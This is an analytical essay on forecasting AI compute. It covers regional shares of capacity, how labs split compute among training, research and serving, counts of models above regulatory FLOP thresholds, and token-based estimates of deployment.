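Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of power capacity will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, based on work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. If Chinese hardware still delivers only 40% as much compute per watt as everyone else's, China would then have less than 7% of total compute, measured in H100e. Even that may be too high if Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's.

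The forecast for Europe starts from a list of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It assumes that companies will build most of them and that European policy will stay about as ambitious as it is now. The listed data centres total about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. The 2031 figure is 5.6% of a world total of about 370 gigawatts, which matches the forecast share of slightly above 5%.

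The figures for 2026 fit less well. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, so Europe's 2 gigawatts at the end would be 5% only if the world total grew to 40. If the world added 30 gigawatts, as Patel suggested, Europe's share would be about 3%, and its capacity would have to grow much faster than the world's for two years to reach the 8% forecast for 2028. If the world total were 150 gigawatts by then, for example, Europe would need 12 gigawatts, six times what it is likely to have at the end of 2026.

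The later decline from 8% to just above 5% may come partly from the method, because fewer projects have been announced for later years, while the world total is based on trends in chip supply instead of announcements. Europe 2031 says that its list may miss unannounced sites, but that these should partly offset the listed projects that companies never build.

The forecast gives the rest of the world 11%, or about 41 gigawatts. Large announced projects listed in the forecast account for almost 24 of those gigawatts. The United States gets the remainder, just under 70%, so any error in the other regions' shares changes the US share too. The forecast also defines the regional shares differently. Europe's share counts data centres in Europe, including those of US companies, while China's is based on a list of owners.

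Power and export rules affect the regions differently. Chips limit China more than electricity does, so surplus power at Horinger adds little compute. Europe can buy American chips but needs grid connections, and even optimistic plans take years. Europe 2031 therefore projects that a more ambitious policy adopted in 2026 would add most of its capacity only in 2030 and 2031. The policy could raise Europe's share to 15%, mostly by reducing the United States' share, because chip makers are already producing nearly as much as they can.

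### Testing a constant share

The United States received about 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, up from about 62% earlier. A forecast that held its share constant would have been a fifth too low for the United States and about 70% too high for all other countries combined, which received 22% instead of 38%. Europe's share of existing compute also appears to have changed, falling from 6–7% in early 2025 to about 5%.

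IFP's forecast implies that China's share will fall too. IFP expects Chinese companies to have access to 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027, 1.9 times as much as in 2026. The spending and sales trends suggest a world total of 110 to 135 million by then, 2.2 to 2.7 times the roughly 50 million a year earlier. China's share by use would drop to between 6.5% and 8%.

Export decisions could change China's share considerably. If the United States had approved all 3.4 million requested chips and companies had shipped them in 2026, China would have received about 11% of the year's new compute from those chips alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would exceed what China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

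In November 2026, the Commerce Department instead tightened the rules on rented compute. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already cancelled a $150 million lease, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption that could cover some of ByteDance's work. ChinaTalk also doubts that the department will fully enforce the rule.

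IFP made its forecast before the rule and included 2.8 million H100e of rented compute in 2027. Without the rented compute, China would have 6 million H100e, or 4.4–5.5% of the world total. A forecaster should estimate domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggling and rentals separately for each plausible set of export rules, because assuming a constant share hides the effect of the decisions that matter most.

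## Dividing compute among training, research and serving

An AI developer divides its compute between building models and running them for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after putting roughly three quarters into research and development (R&D) in 2024. Published estimates of the share that goes to training range from 7% to 90%, mostly because they define training differently. The split affects how large the next models can be, how many customers a company can serve and how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds.

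### What a developer does with its chips

Dean divides a leading lab's compute among six uses:

- **Training runs** produce the models. They begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and continue with post-training, which often uses reinforcement learning (RL) to reward successful attempts at tasks. A final training run is one that produces a version the developer releases.
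- **Synthetic data generation** uses existing models to write material for training later ones.
- **Research experiments** test new methods, usually on a smaller scale than a final run.
- **Research automation** means running models to help the developer's own staff with research.
- **External deployment** serves customers.
- **Monitoring** uses cheaper models to check what other models read and write.

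Generating synthetic data and automating research both involve running a trained model, so they are inference even though no customer sees the output. In Dean's figures for 2024, serving customers takes 33% of compute, but all inference outside the training runs takes 56%. Counting the inference within RL would raise that share further, because much of RL's compute goes to generating the attempts it rewards. The 33% is the relevant figure for forecasting revenue, and the larger figure is relevant for forecasting demand for chips designed for inference.

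### AI 2027's split

Dean expects the leading AI company, which he models on OpenAI, to devote a larger share of its compute to research by the end of 2027 and smaller shares to training runs and serving customers.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
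| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The late-2027 column depends on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over most AI research. The company then has plenty of research labour but too little compute to test all its ideas, so experiments take the largest share. It also delays releasing its best models, which reduces the share for customers. Even so, compute for customers grows about 24-fold, from roughly 80,000 to 2 million H100e, because the company's total grows 60-fold.

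Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess, and some of the numbers don't fit his explanations. He supports the 40% for training in 2024 with two examples, a four-month pre-training run on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of RL on the same number. Together these would use only 22% of the 250,000 H100e that he thinks OpenAI had on average that year. His rule for monitoring would give about 1% in late 2027, but he forecasts 4%.

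### What OpenAI spent

OpenAI's finances can be used to check the early columns. Epoch AI combined press reports of the company's 2024 compute spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make 2024 research spending $2 billion and total R&D spending $5 billion, or 74% of all compute spending.

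Only about $480 million of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Most of it was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The other $4.5 billion of R&D spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work.

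These figures are uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter of the year was still a projection. They probably also leave out the cost of running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products. The assumption that OpenAI was spreading research costs over two years matters less, since spreading them over three would raise R&D from 74% of spending to 77%.

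Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models that each company released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

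The share for final runs would be higher if measured in operations instead of dollars, because developers plan these runs to keep chips busy, while chips sit idle more often during experiments. If final runs got twice as many operations from each chip-hour as other R&D did, 10% of the spending would buy 18% of the operations.

Dean and Epoch AI roughly agree on how much compute went to R&D in 2024, but not on how OpenAI used it:

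| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 7% (final runs only) |
| Other R&D | 25% | 66% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 26% |

Part of the difference is that Dean counts attempts at next-generation models that OpenAI might never release as training runs. The investor documents, which may also use a broad definition, put training at 44% of spending.

Dean expected the share for customers to slip to 30% in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that inference for OpenAI's products took about half, a gap that definitions can't explain. If inference took half of that year's $16.3 billion bill, spending on it would have risen from $1.8 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion, while R&D rose from $5 billion to about the same amount. A forecaster who predicted the total correctly but kept the 2024 shares would have expected only $4.3 billion for inference.

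A lab's final training runs can also shrink while its total R&D compute grows. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. The compute used to train a lab's latest model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its researchers have.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The highest estimate of training's share comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that GATE allocates 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 2025, then 70% from 2026 to 2028, and suggests that GATE may count experiments as training.

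Training's share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was 7% if training means the final runs of released models, 44% if it means everything OpenAI labelled training, and 74% if it means all R&D. The choice of definition could therefore explain most of the gap between 7% and GATE's 90%. Even under the broadest definition, GATE's figure is 16 percentage points too high for OpenAI in 2024 and about 40 points too high in 2025, when R&D used only half of the company's compute.

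One lab's split, such as OpenAI's 40% for training, is also weak evidence about the worldwide split, because many users outside the frontier labs mostly run models and train few large ones.

Forecasts for the wider market disagree about when inference overtakes training. The consultancy Futurum (2026) puts parity in 2024 and expects inference to take 71.7% of "AI platforms infrastructure" spending by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) puts the crossover in 2033. Futurum measures spending, while ABI Research measures the gigawatts that cloud customers use. The market Futurum covers is expected to reach $149 billion in 2030, by its own forecast, which is about a fifth of what four hyperscalers plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Neither forecast covers enough of the world's compute to show how the total is divided.

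Epoch AI's projection from May 2026 extends the world's inference capacity to 2032 with growth of 3.4 times a year, but it calculates what the chips could produce if all of them served a model. A forecaster would still have to subtract the chips used for training and research to predict how much inference the world will actually run.

### From training compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning carry the division one step further, from a total for training to individual models. They want to know how many models will exceed thresholds such as the one in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps). Their method has five steps:

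1. Project the total compute for AI work. It grows about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of 3.4, from Dean, and 6.3, the historical growth in compute used to train notable models. Dean's figure gets three quarters of the weight.
2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. These shares follow Dean, except that he expected 20% by the end of 2027.
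3. Choose the size of each year's largest model by drawing its share of all training compute from between 5% and 50%.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes.
5. Fill each size band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, then count the models above each threshold.

Step 4 uses a regularity in data from 2017 to 2023. The fraction of a year's training compute that goes to models of size *m* or smaller is

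*A(m) = (m / M)^k*

where *M* is the size of the largest model and *k* is between 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get 9%, and so on. In 2023 the actual figures were 90% and 8.6%.

Kumar and Manning repeat the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

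| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models depends surprisingly little on the total. If the total doubles and the largest model keeps its share, every model can be twice as large, but there are no more models within a factor of ten of the largest. When *k* is 1 and models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten contains about 2.3/*s* models, where *s* is the largest model's share of training compute. The number of new models above a threshold *X* in one year is then

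*N = (2.3 / s) × log₁₀(M / X)*

Kumar and Manning's sampled values of *s* have a median of about 16%, which gives between 14 and 15 models per factor of ten. In their full simulation, the median number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028.

The largest model's share therefore strongly affects the count. If that share is 5% instead of 50%, each factor of ten contains ten times as many models. Past shares include 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. Kumar and Manning favour low values for future years because they expect more developers to train models near the frontier. Drawing evenly from the same range instead lowers the median count for 2028 from 165 to 137.

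### The growth rate

Kumar and Manning appear to have misread Dean's growth rate of 3.4x a year. That rate applies only to the leading company, and multiplies 2.25x growth in the world total by 1.5x growth in the company's share. Kumar and Manning describe the 1.5x as growth in the share of the world's AI compute used for AI work. That share can't keep growing by half every year, since most AI chips in operation already do AI work.

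Using 2.25 for the whole industry lowers the weighted average from 4.1 to 3.3:

*0.75 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 3.3*

The formula for *N* gives a rough estimate of how this affects the forecast. The calculation below starts from the 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP that notable models used in 2023 and sets *s* at 16%. At the original growth rate, its results closely match the yearly increases in the published median for models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

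| Year | Increase in published median | New models, growth of 4.1 | New models, growth of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| 2026 | 32 | 32 | 27 |
| 2027 | 40 | 39 | 33 |
| 2028 | 48 | 48 | 40 |

At the lower rate, the total for 2028 is about 143 models, including the 23 that the simulation gives for the end of 2024, compared with 165 in the paper. The count falls by only 13%, although the largest model of 2028 would be about a third of its original size. The error therefore matters much more to someone forecasting the largest training run than to a regulator who wants to know how many models to expect.

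The lower rate may not be better, however, because models above 10²⁵ FLOP come mostly from large developers, whose compute has grown faster than the world's. Dean's forecast shares for the five frontier labs imply that their combined compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, almost the same as the 3.4 that Kumar and Manning used. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025. A rate near 4 is therefore reasonable for these labs in the short term, but it can't last long if the world total grows only 2.25-fold a year.

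Kumar and Manning's assumptions are also in some tension. Dean's 3.4 is high because he expects compute to concentrate in the leading company, but their low shares for the largest model are based on the assumption that more developers will compete at the frontier.

Errors in the training share have even less effect on the count. By the same formula, cutting the share from 40% to 30% removes about two new models a year.

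### How well the forecast has done

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023. Its 90% intervals contained the true number of models in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had estimated the method's parameters from 2017–2023 data, which included the test years. Some of the intervals were also wide. For models above 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the true number was 54. In four of the twelve tests with fixed thresholds, both the forecast and the true number were zero.

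The result for 2024 is somewhat better evidence because Kumar and Manning left that year out when estimating the parameters. The simulation gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI counted 24. But Kumar and Manning had set the size of 2024's largest model to match the data, so this wasn't a fully independent test either.

By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models, six more than at the start of the year. At that rate, the total would reach about 45 by the end of the year, the same as Kumar and Manning's median. However, Epoch AI reported that all six had appeared within two months, and at that faster rate the total would reach about 55. Both totals are inside the interval of 32 to 64.

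The forecast for 2028 is probably too low because the underlying database includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train, and misses many that are far smaller than the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. By 2028, a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP could be a thousandth of the size of the largest. Kumar and Manning allowed for this by drawing *k* from between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives smaller models more compute, and their median more than doubled, to 359. Their published interval of 103 to 306 doesn't account for the missing models.

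Epoch AI's report also has a competing forecast that starts from the largest training run instead of the world total. It assumes that the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, then uses historical patterns to estimate the number and size of other models that developers will release. The forecast is for about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The two forecasts are not independent, because both use the same database of notable models.

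A forecast that starts from individual models can produce a total that the world couldn't supply. When Epoch AI added up the power needed for all the training runs in an early version of its forecast, the total for 2030 was unreasonably high in both the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI lowered its assumptions about investment in the largest run.

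## Forecasting deployment from compute and from demand

Deployment is AI in use, measured in users, tokens processed or copies of a model running at once. Forecasters can estimate it from supply, by calculating how many tokens the available chips can process, or from demand, by multiplying the number of users by how much each one uses. Deployment can't exceed the lower of the two. Anthropic's customers want more than its compute can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so supply is the better guide to its deployment. For OpenAI in 2024, Dean's supply and demand estimates are both about 2 trillion tokens a day, but both depend on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two.

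### From chips to tokens

The number of tokens a company can process each second is

*Q = C × r × u / w*

where *C* is its inference compute in H100e, *r* is the rated speed of one H100, *u* is utilisation (the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve) and *w* is the number of operations per token. For most language models, *w* is about twice the number of parameters, the learned values in the model, that each token passes through.

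Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers in 2024. He calculates that at 10% utilisation they could process about 800 trillion tokens in the year, or 2.2 trillion a day. At the H100's 16-bit speed, this implies about 300 billion operations per token, which fits a model with 150 billion active parameters. The daily total is equivalent to 29 million tokens per H100e.

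The 10% is a guess, and the result would be 1.1 trillion tokens a day at 5% or 4.4 trillion at 20%. Utilisation is low partly because companies need enough chips for their busiest hours. Ramp, a US company that manages corporate cards and spending, found that Sundays accounted for only 6.3% of businesses' weekly tokens in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If Saturdays are as quiet, a company with just enough chips for an average weekday would use 82% of that capacity over the week, before counting idle time at night.

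The work per token changes too. Microsoft has said that better software alone gave it 90% more tokens from the same chip in a year, according to Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* A forecast that kept *w* and *u* constant would have missed nearly half of the tokens the chip could produce after that improvement.

### Why memory often sets the limit

To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read this model about 48 times a second and write at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. Its rated 8-bit arithmetic speed would allow about 14,000 tokens a second, so serving one user at a time would use about 0.3% of that speed.

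Companies reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch. The chip reads the parameters once and writes the next token for everyone. But it must also read a separate cache for each user, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. With *b* users in the batch, each one gets

*v = B / (W + b × K)*

tokens a second, where *B* is the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second), *W* is the size of the model and *K* is the size of one user's cache. Larger batches produce more tokens in total but slow down each user. The caches also have to fit in memory, which limits the batch size.

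Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process many input tokens at once, so rated speed is usually the limit there.

Bandwidth and memory size don't always rise in proportion to rated speed. By Dean's figures, Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the H100's rated speed but only 2.2 times its bandwidth. The US company Cerebras makes the WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole wafer, which has 5,800 times the H100's bandwidth but only 44 gigabytes of memory. Just holding a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take 114 of these chips.

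### How many copies AI 2027 expects

The number of model copies running at once equals the total tokens generated per second divided by the speed of each copy. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers.

| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for AI researchers | 400,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Model size, in parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
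| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 430 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 69 million | 258 million |

Dean assumes that the company has designed its own inference chip, equal to 100 H100s in rated speed and 200 in bandwidth. He first works out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips. If each chip runs 440 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model, the company gets 440,000 copies that each write 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips runs only ten copies, it gets 1,000 copies that each write 1,350 tokens a second. These copies are 30 times as fast, but together they write only about a fifteenth as many tokens per second.

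The early-2027 estimate lies between these extremes. The formula for *v* gives the same estimate if four chips share each model and serve 300 copies. Together the four chips read 2,880 terabytes a second. Each step reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 7.5 terabytes of caches, so each copy writes 230 tokens a second.

However, this estimate requires the chips to run at 86% of their rated speed, compared with the 10% utilisation Dean assumed for 2024. Writing 69 million tokens a second with a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, and 400,000 H100e can do at most 1.6 × 10²¹, even with 4-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the company could run only about 140,000 copies at the same token rate per copy. The late-2027 estimate needs only 26% because it assumes a much smaller model.

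Three assumptions matter most:

- **Compute.** The number of copies is proportional to the company's total compute and to the 6% share, so doubling either one doubles the copies.
- **Model size.** Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the model to a fifth of its size while making it far more capable. At its original size, the late-2027 copies would need about 130% of the chips' rated speed, which is impossible.
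- **Text per copy.** Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens. His figures imply a cache of 25 gigabytes per copy, about a tenth of what the model dimensions he gives would need without compression. Current models can achieve such savings, but agents may need to keep much more text in view. With 200,000 tokens each, the early-2027 copies would slow from 230 to 36 tokens a second, and their caches would not quite fit in memory.

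Dean's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 500 words a second for the end of 2027. At three quarters of a word per token, those copies would write 2.6 times as many tokens as the copies in his table.

### From users to tokens

The demand estimate is

*D = U × n × k*

where *U* is the number of users, *n* is the number of prompts each one sends per day and *k* is the number of tokens per prompt, including the answer and any hidden reasoning.

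Dean's shortcut for estimating demand at OpenAI starts from a February 2024 statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 133 billion tokens. Dean assumes daily output tripled to 400 billion tokens by the middle of the year, then quadrupled to 1.6 trillion after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models. He takes 1 trillion a day as the average for the year and adds an equal number of input tokens. The total is 2 trillion a day, close to the 2.2 trillion he calculated from chips.

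Only the starting figure of 133 billion tokens comes from OpenAI, and the estimate multiplies it by 15 based on assumptions. The average also looks too high. If output rose steadily to 400 billion by the end of June and jumped to 1.6 trillion in mid-September, when o1-preview came out, it would average about 0.7 trillion, or 1.4 trillion with input included. That total is still within the range of the supply estimate, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

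### Repeating the check with newer figures

OpenAI's 2025 disclosures allow a similar check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that in October, OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. That is 8.6 trillion a day. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports that ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day. That is about three a day for each of its 800 million weekly users.

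Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 600,000 H100e for inference in October 2025, if its compute grew steadily that year. At Dean's rate of 29 million tokens per H100e per day, these would process about 17.5 trillion tokens a day. Supply and demand would then match if each ChatGPT prompt used about 3,500 tokens. If Microsoft's 90% gain also applied to OpenAI, they would match at almost 10,000 tokens per prompt. Either number of tokens per prompt is possible, so this check can't show which rate is right.

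Google seems to get more tokens from each chip. It was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, or about 42 trillion a day. If half of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind was serving users, each H100e processed more than 50 million tokens a day. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use its products.

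Anthropic's accounts suggest a still higher rate. Serving paying customers cost it $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, enough to rent about 380,000 H100e for those six months at $1.45 an hour each. It earned $13.1 billion from metered use over the same period, according to Freedom Bunker. US businesses were paying an average of about $0.91 per million tokens at the end of June, according to Ramp data in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT, Codex Usage Limits As Fundraising Plans Reportedly Shrink*. At that price, Anthropic's customers would have used about 80 trillion tokens a day, or 210 million a day per H100e. Anthropic probably charges more than average, but even at three times that price the rate would be 70 million, more than double Dean's.

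Input tokens probably explain much of the difference. Dean assumed equal amounts of input and output in 2024. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* reports that input made up about 97% of the tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna processed in November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Chips process input more efficiently than output, and they can skip most of the work for text they have already processed and cached. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how many input, cached and output tokens the chips can process, but companies rarely publish how their tokens divide among the three.

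### Dividing deployment among applications

An application's share of deployment depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In this invented example, chat has more users and needs more compute, while coding uses more tokens and earns more revenue.

| | Chat | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 million | 10 million |
| Tokens per user per day | 10,000 | 360,000 |
| Relative compute per token | 6 | 1 |
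| Revenue per user per day | $0.10 | $2.10 |
| Share of users | 90% | 10% |
| Share of tokens | 20% | 80% |
| Share of compute | 60% | 40% |
| Share of revenue | 30% | 70% |

Coding agents need less compute per token here because they mostly reread cached text.

Real differences can be even larger. On one day in late November 2026, two OpenAI models each processed about 6.5% of the company's tokens on OpenRouter. Vantage estimates that one accounted for 69.5% of spending and the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, for 0.7%. The day before, OpenAI's models processed almost as many tokens in total for less than a sixth of the money, so shares of spending from a single day are unreliable.

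Free use also makes revenue a less reliable guide to compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's Claude models, which earned nothing directly, cost the company up to $640 million in the first half of 2026. That would be about a fifth of what it spent on serving all its users.

The best evidence on coding also comes from OpenRouter. In November 2025, coding made up 60% of the use of Anthropic's models there and 45% of xAI's, according to Tunguz (2025). These figures probably overstate coding's share of all use, because OpenRouter mainly serves developers and most people who chat with an AI model use the AI company's own app.

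ChatGPT's share of OpenAI's tokens depends on the average length of a prompt, which is unknown. If ChatGPT prompts averaged 1,000 tokens in October 2025, ChatGPT processed 22% of OpenAI's tokens and the API processed the rest. If they averaged 3,500 tokens, ChatGPT and the API each processed about half.

There is less evidence on search. In May 2026, Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). Its APIs processed 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the monthly total if that total includes API use. The rest came from Google's own products, including search and the Gemini assistant, which these figures don't separate.

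The median company on Ramp spends $12–15 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spend nearly $10,000, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Multiplying the median company's spending by the number of companies would miss most of the market, because the top 1% account for 80% of spending on tokens, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026).

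OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compares departments within businesses. Technical staff send a larger share of their requests to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models than administrative and sales staff do. Use of these models also tended to grow faster in departments where a new model had improved more on relevant tests. But the correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, which could easily be chance, so test scores are a weak basis for forecasting each department's share.

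### When use per person changes

Forecasts that hold tokens per user constant have been badly wrong. Google's monthly tokens grew 330-fold in the two years to May 2026, far more than its user count could have grown. OpenAI's API reached 15 billion tokens a minute by April 2026, according to the personal blog shimonifrah. If that is right, API use grew 2.5-fold in about six months, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million to 900 million.

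Falling prices are one reason. If the price per token falls from *p₀* to *p₁*, a simple forecast of tokens per user is

*k₁ = k₀ × (p₀ / p₁)^ε*

where *k₀* is tokens per user before the change, and *ε*, the elasticity, measures how strongly use responds to price. When *ε* is 1, use rises just enough to keep spending constant. Above 1, a price cut increases spending.

Recent data don't give a stable value for *ε*. According to Ramp, businesses' spending on tokens rose 42% in July 2026, then only 1.5% over August and September and 1.65% in October. The average price fell 35% between the end of June and 20 October. These figures imply that token use more than doubled from June to October, which gives an elasticity of about 1.9. Excluding July, spending was almost flat as prices fell, so the elasticity was close to 1. July's growth may have had little to do with price, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6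 that month.

The response of demand to a single model's price is even less useful for forecasting total demand. When OpenAI discounted two models in July and August 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. But OpenAI gained most of its extra share from other labs, so total use must have grown much less.

Longer agent tasks also raise tokens per user, often more than in proportion to their length, because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step task processes 55,000 tokens and a 100-step task processes about 5 million, or 92 times as many. Caching avoids much of the compute for rereading, but token totals still include the reread tokens.

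Token use by OpenAI's staff shows how far use can rise. As a check on his 2024 figures, Dean calculated that employees would use about 800,000 tokens a day each. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI later said its researchers were using about $600 worth a day. Even at $10 per million tokens, that is 60 million tokens, 75 times Dean's figure. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the company's heaviest user went through 100 billion tokens a month in mid-2026. That is about 3.3 billion a day, more than 4,000 times Dean's figure.

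Counting requests instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because people also switch to larger models. OpenAI found that requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to its frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold. If those models received a fifth of requests at first and needed ten times as much compute per request as the others, compute per user would have risen 2.75-fold.

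For now, most business use of AI follows people's working hours. Ramp found that Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, Sunday's share of tokens would approach one seventh, or 14%. Until that share begins to rise, forecasters can start from the number of people using AI at work, as long as they allow for growth in tokens per person.

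## Why shares fail when growth is fast and concentrated

An actor's share of a total changes whenever the actor grows faster or slower than the total. Growth rates in AI compute differ widely, so a share can be badly out of date within a year or two. In one simple projection, two labs that together have 20% of the world's compute end up with either 51% or 84% after five years, depending on whether chip makers expand to meet the labs' demand. Leases can also move large amounts of compute from one company to another overnight. Fixed shares are still hard to beat for forecasts a few months ahead, and sometimes for longer when the data are poor.

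### How shares and the total change together

An actor's share is its compute divided by the total, so the share's growth rate is the difference between their growth rates:

*growth rate of sᵢ = gᵢ − ḡ*, where *ḡ = Σⱼ sⱼ × gⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the continuous growth rate of actor *i*, and *ḡ* is the growth rate of the total. *ḡ* is the average of the actors' growth rates weighted by share, because a large actor adds more compute than a small one growing at the same rate. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it for competing types in a population. The equation implies that all shares stay fixed only if all actors grow at the same rate.

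The average itself also changes. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof. The average can change because the shares change or because the actors' own rates change. Each share changes by *sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)* per unit of time, so the effect of changing shares is

*Σᵢ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)gᵢ = Σᵢ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)²*

The two sides are equal because *Σᵢ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)ḡ* is zero. The right-hand side is the share-weighted variance of the growth rates, which is never negative. If every actor grows at its own constant rate, the total's growth rate rises even though no actor's does, because the fast growers make up a growing share of the total.

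The world population growth rate rose slightly in the late 1970s for this reason. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, found that national growth rates were falling by an average of 0.0046 percentage points a year around the start of 1979. The variance in growth rates between countries added 0.0079 points a year, so world growth rose from 1.722% to 1.732% over three years. By 1982, national rates were falling fast enough to outweigh the effect of the variance.

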